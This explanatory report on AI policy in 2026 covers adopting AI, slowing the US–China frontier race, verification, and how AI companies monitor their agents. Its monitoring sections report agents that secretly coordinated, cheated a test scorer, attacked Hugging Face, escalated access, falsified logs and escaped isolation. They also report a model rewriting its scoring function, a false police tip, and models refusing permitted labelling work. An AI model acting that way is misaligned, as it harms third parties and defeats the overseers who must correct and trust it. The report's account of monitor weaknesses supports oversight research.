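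### When does waiting pay?

Falling prices are one reason to wait. Suppose a health ministry can buy an AI system for $10 million now or $5 million next year, and the system would save it $4 million a year. Over five years, buying now saves $20 million for $10 million, a net gain of $10 million. Waiting a year saves $16 million for $5 million, a net gain of $11 million. Waiting is worthwhile when the price falls by more than the system would save in a year. If the system saved $6 million a year, buying now would be better.

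Falling prices are mainly a reason to avoid commitments that the ministry can't easily undo, such as a data centre or a ten-year contract. If it rents AI by the month, it can start today and still benefit when prices fall.

A country that waits can also learn from other countries' mistakes. A school system that had waited for the results of the trials in Nigeria and Tennessee would have reason not to leave pupils alone with an AI tutor. But some country has to go first, and results from one country may not apply in another. Kenya, for example, can't use a trial in English to learn how well a model understands Kikuyu.

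Weak evidence of benefits is a better reason for caution, particularly in poor countries. The National's writer points out that nobody can yet say rigorously whether AI tools achieve more per dollar of aid. A clinic that spends $50,000 on an AI system can't spend that money on a nurse. Even in software, where AI has made people faster, much of the gain has yet to reach customers. MBIE cites research in which countries with clear AI strategies outperform the others, but countries with capable governments are probably better both at writing strategies and at most other things, so the strategies may not be the cause.

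A country loses something by waiting if it learns nothing in the meantime. A health ministry that runs a small trial for a year will know much more about what to buy than one that only puts off the decision. In the delay example, the country that caught up within three years presumably did something useful while it waited.

### Full refusal or selective use?

A government can refuse AI in some places and use it in others. The table compares this with refusing it everywhere.

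| | Full refusal | Selective use |
|---|---|---|
| Output | No direct gain from AI | Gains where AI works well |
| Attacks by people using AI | Continue, and defenders have no AI | Continue, but defenders can use AI too |
| AI's mistakes | Only those that reach the country from abroad | Some at home, mostly in the chosen fields |
| Loss of a foreign supplier | Little direct effect | Disruption, which a fallback can limit |
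| Changing course later | Few people know how to use AI | Experienced people can expand its use or stop it |

Full refusal better protects a country from mistakes and dependence. It would make sense for a country that expected very little benefit from AI, or that thought its government couldn't control how officials used it. A government that would use AI mainly to watch its critics, for example, might serve its citizens better by abstaining.

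For most other countries, selective use looks better. Kerry and Mishra suggest that each government choose two or three priority industries, develop tests suited to them, and use public purchasing to bring AI into everyday work. Bangladesh, for instance, could use AI that analyses images to check the quality of the clothes it already makes. Officials may choose the wrong industries, but they can reduce this risk by letting private firms make their own decisions and choosing only for public services and the systems everyone depends on.

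A country could sensibly start with tasks where people can check the result and carry on without AI if they have to. A port authority could use a model to look for flaws in its software, for example, while the courts waited for better evidence. If the trial went badly, the port authority could end it within weeks. A country that had refused AI everywhere for ten years would need far longer to reverse its decision, because it would first have to train people to advise it on what to buy.

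## Would a leading country lose its lead by slowing down?

Only the United States and China have companies close to the frontier, so the pace of frontier AI depends mostly on those two countries. The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would keep going and take the lead. Based on evidence from late 2026, American companies could probably give up a few months of progress and stay ahead, because they have far more compute and Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. A slowdown of a year or two would be much riskier unless China slowed down too.

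### The case against slowing down

So far, companies that fell behind in AI have often been able to catch up. The strongest argument against restraint is that self-improving AI would end this pattern, so a country that lost its lead in such AI might never get it back.

Suppose China trails the United States by seven months. If capabilities, by some measure, double every seven months, the American models are twice as capable. If AI speeds up research until capabilities double every month, a seven-month lead makes them 128 times as capable (2⁷). A country with that advantage might disable its rival's data centres and prevent it from catching up.

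Self-improving AI would also let competitors gain more from a pause. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that a company that pauses for a month today lets its competitors gain about a month. If AI could do all of a competitor's research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, that competitor might gain the equivalent of several months from the same pause.

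President Trump has a simpler reason for rejecting a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote on 21 September, and he then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). His former AI adviser David Sacks estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to Rodriguez's *China's AI runs on American chips*.

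AI self-improvement could make a small lead very valuable, but that doesn't mean the leader should go faster. Two countries on the same path stay seven months apart however fast progress becomes, so the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the other country or has some further advantage, such as more compute. Being first is also no advantage if the leader can't control the AI it has built.

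Trying to gain a permanent lead is also dangerous because the rival can see it coming. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a 2025 study by former Google head Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. They expected any state that openly sought a monopoly on superintelligence to provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres.

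### The case for slowing down

An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared at the end of July 2026, and the debate grew as details of the Hugging Face breach came out, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

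His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that he thought a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

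Amodei considers the calls for a pause in 2023 premature, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can, which makes the extra time more useful (Carlsmith's sweet spot rests on a similar idea). He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
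2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. He still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and had barred new frontier models for 14 days from helping to build their successors. Amodei wanted Congress to require a bar of 60 to 90 days.

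Amodei also wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. But he hoped to gain "an extra year or two", and by his own account American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Most of that time therefore has to come from China slowing down too, either by agreement or because its progress depends on America's.

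Both sides of this debate have a stake in the outcome. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and that a speed limit could help it stay ahead. On the other side, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the threat from China since 2018 to argue against regulation and for military contracts. The size of the lead and the likely effect of a slowdown on it are better evidence than how sincere either side is.

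### How far ahead is the United States?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published the most direct attempt to estimate how much of a lead a slowdown would give up. The estimate starts from the research group Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but ChinaTalk's writer thinks the true gap is about two months longer because American companies keep their best models in-house longer than Chinese companies do.

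Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at three to six months, while Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that it might widen to nine. The gap can change quickly. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, had temporarily cut the lead from 18 months to 6.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The time China will take to reach today's frontier has to be forecast, and it could be quite different if China's supply of chips changes.

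ChinaTalk explains the gap with an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese companies, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of that through distillation. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch AI observed.

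ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another. Chinese companies can also buy older training data cheaply, read about methods that American companies have already shown to work, or steal secrets.

### What would halving American compute cost?

Sixteen is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months:

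lead from compute = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio) months

Halving American compute would reduce the ratio from 16 to 8, which is three doublings instead of four. The American lead from compute would then shrink by about 3.25 months, from 13 months to 9.75.

The effect on the actual lead depends on how much of the gap Chinese companies recover through distillation, which might still be 6.5 months or might still be half the gap.

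| American compute relative to Chinese | Lead from compute alone | Actual lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Actual lead if it recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 times | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| 4 times | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Twice | 3.25 | −3.25 | 1.6 |

The third column can't be right in every row, because it implies that Chinese companies could overtake American ones by copying models worse than their own. The last column is more plausible for large cuts. In both columns the United States keeps a lead after one halving, which supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

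The time gained from a doubling of compute is the least certain number here. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025, equates ten times the compute with one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the top of that range, losing one doubling could erase the whole lead. But if distillation recovers a fixed share of the gap, the time gained per doubling doesn't matter. Going from four doublings to three then removes a quarter of the current lead, or just under two months of a seven-month lead.

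The formula also applies to a single cut. If a law froze American compute while China's doubled every year, a 16-fold American lead would disappear in four years. China would struggle to grow that fast under American export controls on chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has named those controls as his company's main problem, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Even so, a long slowdown is much riskier than a short one.

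Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives reason to doubt that Chinese companies could make up for having a tenth of their rivals' compute by borrowing their ideas. Even a company that understood a rival's new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and by then the rival would have moved on.

This calculation might not hold for self-improving AI, since nobody has past data on how self-improvement scales with compute. If AI does the research, compute determines how many AI systems can work on it, and the 16-fold advantage could be worth more than 13 months. But a country that halves its compute also halves the number of AI systems it can put to work on research.

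### Is China tied to the American pace?

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat. If the boat slows down, so does the skier. The scholar writing in The Conversation concludes that American regulation could improve American security by slowing China's access to advanced AI.

There is good evidence that followers keep up with the leader partly through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan, a technology researcher in Washington, estimates that the gap between leader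 and followers could almost double without distillation.

American companies are trying to stop rivals from distilling their models. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that companies can hide a model's reasoning but not the steps it takes when a customer uses it to write code, and China seems to copy more in coding than in any other area.

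If defences against distillation work, the United States will have a longer lead but less influence over China's speed. Chinese developers who are 13 months behind and can't distil American models won't slow down when American developers do, so if distillation stops completely, each month of American delay will shorten the lead by a month. Amodei wants both a slowdown and stronger action against distillation. These aims are consistent, but supporters of the plan can't count on the full benefit of both.

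Some Chinese companies may choose to stop copying the leaders' models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that, by one account, he said copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass it.

### What if companies only delay releases?

A government could instead let companies keep building new models but make them wait longer before releasing them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk expects something like this. He thinks research is unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities. ChinaTalk doesn't count delayed release as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

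ChinaTalk puts the American lead over China at seven months for public models and nine months including unreleased ones. If American companies waited six months longer to release each model, the effect would depend on how much Chinese companies rely on new American models. If they rely on them entirely, they would also be delayed by six months, so the public gap would stay at seven months and the true gap would grow to 15. If they don't rely on them at all, the public gap would shrink to one month and the true gap would stay at nine. The true lead doesn't shrink in either case, although in the second, voters and investors might think China had caught up.

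This depends on three assumptions. The first is that Chinese companies have little left to learn from models already on the market. The second is that American companies can pay for research while their best products earn nothing. ChinaTalk expects them to take some loss. The third is that nobody steals the unreleased models, since a thief who copied one model's weights (its trained parameters) could undo months of delay in a day.

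Release delays are also weak protection against the danger that worries Amodei most. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and delaying public release wouldn't have stopped them. Delays work better against criminals who would misuse a public model, especially if defenders get early access, as they did with Mythos Preview.

### How China sees it

Chinese officials have asked for rules on AI more often than the Trump administration has. Xi Jinping urged strong regulation at a conference in Shanghai in July, and China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called in September for a global framework based on consensus. China has also had binding AI regulations since 2021, which are stronger evidence than speeches that it is willing to regulate AI.

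Amodei's proposal was much less welcome. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In a calmer article for the same newspaper, the director of a cyberspace institute at Fudan University welcomed the comparison with Cold War arms control but warned that the United States could use such language to shape international rules to its own advantage. He said China would not give up its right to develop advanced technology.

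This objection has some force. Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible" and would keep advanced chips from China, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes. To Beijing, the offer looks like a request to slow down and stay in second place. Americans who want China's cooperation may have to decide how much of the lead to give up for it.

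Few Americans seem ready to use their country's lead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If people always want a larger lead, they will never treat the one they have as a reason to slow down.

China may also have different priorities. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, wide adoption and robots than about being first to AI with general human abilities. That makes a sudden Chinese push for the lead less likely, but by June 2026 Chinese developers were pursuing self-improving AI too, according to South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026).

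### When is racing the better choice?

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much depends on what each side believes. Two countries each choose to race or to hold back. The prize is worth 100. They split it if they make the same choice, and a country that races alone takes all of it. A disaster reduces each country's payoff by D. The probability of a disaster is 30% if both race, 15% if only one does, and 2% if neither does. If both race, for example, each country's expected payoff is 50 − 0.3 × D.

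| | Expected result if D = 200 | Expected result if D = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | −10 | −100 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 70 | 25 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −30 | −75 |
| Both hold back | 46 | 40 |

When D is 200, each country does better by racing, whether its rival races (−10 rather than −30) or holds back (70 rather than 46). Both therefore race and get −10, although both would have got 46 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks American AI companies see their own position the same way. When D is 500, each country does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. The change happens between about 333 and 385, where each country does better by doing the opposite of its rival.

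The two sides needn't agree about D. If American leaders estimate D at 500 and Chinese leaders estimate it at 200, the United States holds back and China races. The Americans then expect −75, which is bad but, by their own estimate, still better than the −100 they would get by racing.

Two of the other invented numbers matter as much as D. One is the zero that a country gets if it holds back. If China depends partly on American progress, the United States might still get 30 of the 100 after slowing down, and holding back would then be its better choice even with D at 200. Someone who believes the ChinaTalk estimate can therefore favour restraint while fearing disaster less than Amodei does.

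The other is the 15% risk from a lone racer. If that risk were 28%, nearly as high as when both countries race, a country should race if its rival races and hold back if its rival holds back, even with D at 500. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would, so in this version the outcome depends almost entirely on verification.

### The precedent of biological weapons

The United States has given up a dangerous technology on its own before. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ended the programme to develop them and ordered the destruction of the stockpile. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed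 tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, which is a clear warning about trusting a rival's signature. The treaty had no system of inspections, and Soviet leaders apparently suspected that the Americans were cheating too. But Nixon's decision didn't cause the United States to lose the Cold War or suffer a biological attack. The country had nuclear weapons to deter such an attack, and it gave up little by renouncing germ weapons, which were unpredictable and which poorer enemies could have copied.

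Restraint is harder with AI than it was with biological weapons. Biological weapons had no customers, while AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and AI might help to cure diseases. The United States had a stronger weapon in reserve in 1969, but it has no obvious substitute for frontier AI if a rival pulls far ahead.

Other differences make restraint easier. Nobody is asking the United States to renounce AI, and it could keep using every existing model while it slowed down. Chinese companies would lose some of the best work they learn from, whereas the Soviet programme could continue without American research to copy. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is also harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine factory.

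### What would verification need?

A slowdown agreement has to specify something inspectors can measure. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes limiting how many gigawatts of new data centres the United States and China can build. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, so satellites could detect violations by spotting the construction, power lines and cooling equipment. But the limit is crude, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power.

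Measuring capabilities directly would be better, but Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued on ModelTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has since proposed one measure, "perplexity", and published how its models' perplexity improved during pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. But American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and most of this comes after pretraining. A company could keep to a limit on pretraining perplexity and still make its models much more capable.

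Verification would therefore have to cover at least how many chips there are, what they are used for and whether any sites are hidden. Chips and sites leave physical traces, but how the chips are used is much harder to check, because a chip training a new model looks the same from outside as one running an existing model for customers. Inspectors would need access to the machines or trustworthy records from them, and neither government wants the other's inspectors to see its secrets.

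Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, says the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence doesn't exist yet. In an interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he also calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He and his brother Edouard expect a deal only after a deadly accident, and want the means to enforce it ready before then.

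However, verification might not have to be perfect. By ChinaTalk's figures, China would have to quadruple its compute to eliminate a lead of 6.5 months, even if distillation still helped it catch up as much as it does now. To do that secretly, it would need hidden data centres with three times the capacity of all its known ones. So inspectors could miss a small violation without the United States losing its lead. That would change if a new method of self-improvement made a small hidden cluster enough to close the gap.

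AI could help with some of this work by comparing satellite images with electricity data and picking out sites for people to examine. Suppose a model checks 100,000 industrial sites, ten of which hide data centres, and it catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Inspectors would then have about 1,009 sites to examine instead of 100,000. A fallible tool is useful here because inspectors can visit the flagged sites and find out whether it was right.

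An AI inspector inside a data centre might read one country's secret records and tell the other only whether that country had broken the agreement. This would keep the records secret, but both governments would have to trust the inspector and the chips it ran on. Each would suspect the other of training it to overlook something or feeding it false records. They could test it on staged violations first, but a government that wanted to cheat would look for a violation that the tests had left out.

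The two countries could begin with measures that expose fewer secrets. The Fudan scholar suggests reporting incidents to each other, agreeing on tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions, and keeping emergency channels open. The White House had already taken steps towards an incident hotline with China in September. These measures wouldn't slow either country down, but they would show officials whether the other side reports its failures honestly before relying on it for anything larger.

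## How do AI systems monitor other AI systems today, and how much do they catch?

AI companies already use AI monitors to check the agents that work on their own computers, though no AI inspector yet exists for a treaty between rival countries. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes these monitors, which companies often build from their own models, as the main oversight of such agents. In tests, good monitors catch most of the misconduct that people have found and labelled. But when misconduct is rare, false alarms can outnumber real alerts by more than 60 to 1.

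Companies have good reason to monitor their own agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study, finished before the Hugging Face breach, of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without people knowing.

### Why people can't do it alone

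In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and the test accidentally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many worked together on ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They obtained credentials from Hugging Face and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data.

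Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, many of them millions of tokens long. The agents' message board had also left about 1.2 million file fragments, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

If the average transcript contained a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, the whole set came to nearly a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to finish it. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, enough for AI to read the whole set in under four minutes. They used about $400,000 worth of AI, which OpenAI provided free.

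Human review is limited by the reviewer's skill as well as by the volume of material. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI called it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

METR called its AI analysts "often-unreliable" and accepted that they may have made errors nobody caught. Their biases probably influenced the investigators' impressions. One of the analysts, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI had also used Sol to run some of the agents in the test. METR's methods would not have been reliable if the analysts had tried to deceive it.

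Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that nobody could have understood the data without relying heavily on AI, and that the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying. Agents had also falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

These problems make METR's account of what the agents were trying to do less trustworthy than its message totals. The totals are largely a matter of counting, but an AI had to judge what each message was for. METR's classifier was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They could then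 test an AI analyst's explanation by experiment.

### OpenAI's layers

In March, OpenAI already had an AI monitor that read its coding agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). But the company wasn't running its misalignment monitors on the cybersecurity tests in which the July incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

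OpenAI has since expanded the system considerably. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a series of automated layers followed by a human response. The early layers use little compute, so they can run on a great deal of activity, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

The cheapest layer consists of activation probes. As a model works, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations, and a probe is a small formula that classifies them. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard method. Researchers collect labelled examples, record the model's activations on each, and fit a logistic regression:

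score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, while w and b are numbers chosen to fit the examples. Suppose x has two entries, 2 and 1, w is (1.5, −1) and b is −1. Then w·x + b is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the score is 0.73. A probe would flag this activity if its threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.9. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless work. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sets its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the extra false alarms.

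Probes need little extra computation because the model produces the activations anyway. The AI company Goodfire claims in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that its probes can detect reward hacking efficiently and in real time. But researchers train probes on known examples, so a probe may miss a kind of misconduct that nobody has labelled. OpenAI is still studying this problem. For now, it takes a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag and sends it to the next layer of monitoring. If the probes miss 200 bad cases, that sample will contain about ten of them.

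The next layer is a model that reviews an agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests. OpenAI includes the chain of thought because it can reveal a model's goals as well as its actions. Some of the most sensitive activity, including frontier reinforcement learning runs and OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, skips the probes and goes directly to the reviewing model.

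If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's earlier work, check what a test was for, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses security investigators, which look for incidents that need a response, and separate alignment investigators, which look for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, the system also compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence. This matters because the agents in July had falsified some of their transcripts.

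People respond to the most serious cases. Where OpenAI has switched on paging, high-priority security alerts typically reach its security and training staff within 15 minutes. The staff can then examine the affected systems and contain the problem. Some critical alerts also pause the agent's work automatically.

OpenAI doesn't lower a model's reward when a monitor flags the model during training, because doing so might teach the model to hide its misconduct, which would make the monitor less useful.

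Outside customers get a more limited version of the system. It can pause a conversation and show the user what happened, and businesses can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but it doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. A small firm without a security team may therefore have nobody qualified to judge an alert.

### A replay and a live catch

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from July. Business Today reports that, in the test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their testing environment. The alert came more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident, so responders would have had ample time to stop them.

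The replay is encouraging, but catching a live attack would be better evidence. OpenAI's engineers knew about the incident when they improved the monitors, so the system may be better at detecting that attack than a new one. Recorded agents can't react to being watched or interrupted, as live ones might. The replay also didn't test whether staff would notice the alert among hundreds of others, or how they would decide in the middle of the night whether to stop an expensive experiment. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no outsider has published a check of the result.

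Much of the improvement may come from adding monitors where there were none. That is worth doing, but the improvement is little evidence of how well the monitors would catch an attack designed to evade them.

In September, during a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI thought was isolated. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment.

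This tested people as well as software, and nobody had tuned the monitors to that particular escape. But it is only one case, and a system that caught half of all such escapes would have had an even chance of catching this one. Companies also can't report escapes they never noticed, so a list of catches doesn't show how many they missed. The model had already reached the internet when the alert arrived, and a very fast agent can do a lot of harm in 15 minutes.

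Some incidents take far longer to detect. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026).

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a slower system than OpenAI's, in which AI monitors read transcripts of Anthropic's internal AI use after the work is done. Another limitation is that the monitors are weaker models than the ones they check. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking, and Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against that monitor. The company says most high-risk internal use takes place where monitors are running, but it doesn't publish a percentage.

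Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Diario TI, they concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and only secondarily because of the safeguards. They also noted that human review ran days behind. If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, the risk will rise as models become more capable unless the safeguards improve too.

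Their review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and they didn't change any conclusions while it reviewed their text. Later assessments should have more information, because Anthropic has agreed to give METR researchers the same access to internal systems that its employees have, as Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026).

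Outside reviewers found gaps in monitoring coverage at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of those they reported.

METR also reported that, in an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, a monitor that could read the model's chain of thought flagged about 1% of the model's actions, while one that couldn't read it flagged about 50%. The reasoning seems to have made the actions look justified, much as Sol sided with the agents it was studying. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that companies can't assume a monitor with more to read will catch more.

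Google DeepMind treats its agents as potentially disloyal employees. Its plan, published in June, proposes judging monitoring by how much it covers, how well it detects problems and how quickly it responds. A prototype reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents, and DeepMind says most of what it flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal rather than hostile intent. Diario TI found no published outside review of this system.

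DeepMind's three measures (coverage, ability to detect problems, and speed of response) help compare the incidents. In July, OpenAI failed on coverage because it wasn't running the relevant monitors. In September, it responded quickly. The ability to detect problems is the hardest of the three to judge from incidents, because judging it requires knowing how many problems there were, including those nobody noticed.

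### A test with known answers

One way around this difficulty is to test monitors on transcripts that people have already labelled. Such tests are badly needed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitorability warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson published a pilot study using a METR dataset called MALT, which contains records of frontier models working on METR's tests. In 2025, human reviewers had labelled some of the records for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson gave the records to five AI auditors, including older models that METR had already tried and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. They kept the instructions close to METR's originals so they could compare the results.

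In one of the easier cases, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program to solve a contest problem. Instead, it changed the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass, and explained in its chain of thought what it was doing. Every auditor that reviewed the record recognised this as reward hacking.

At a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. These results may not carry over to real use. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging examples by telling a model to sabotage a task, then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that underperforms without being told to might leave different traces. The reward hacking result also covers only cases that human reviewers had recognised, so an auditor that found a subtle case they missed would have been marked wrong.

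Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the records. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have worked. But a company that upgrades its monitor to a newer model could find that the new model refuses to monitor. Hugging Face had a similar problem when guardrails hindered its own investigation. It would be wise to test for such refusals before an emergency.

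### Why most alarms would be false

The effect of a 5% false-positive rate depends on the base rate, which is how common misconduct is. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, of which 1,000 involve misconduct. A monitor that detects 80% of the bad runs raises 800 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless runs, which adds 49,950 false alerts. Just under 1.6% of the 50,750 alerts are true.

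The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of runs that are bad. In the table, d stays at 80% while f and p vary.

| Bad runs in a million | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
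| 1,000 | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |

The same monitor looks excellent when one run in ten is bad but nearly useless when one in a thousand is. Test sets usually contain plenty of misconduct because researchers need examples to study, so a monitor that does well on them can still overwhelm its users with alerts. In the first row, checking every alert for ten minutes would take one person about 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

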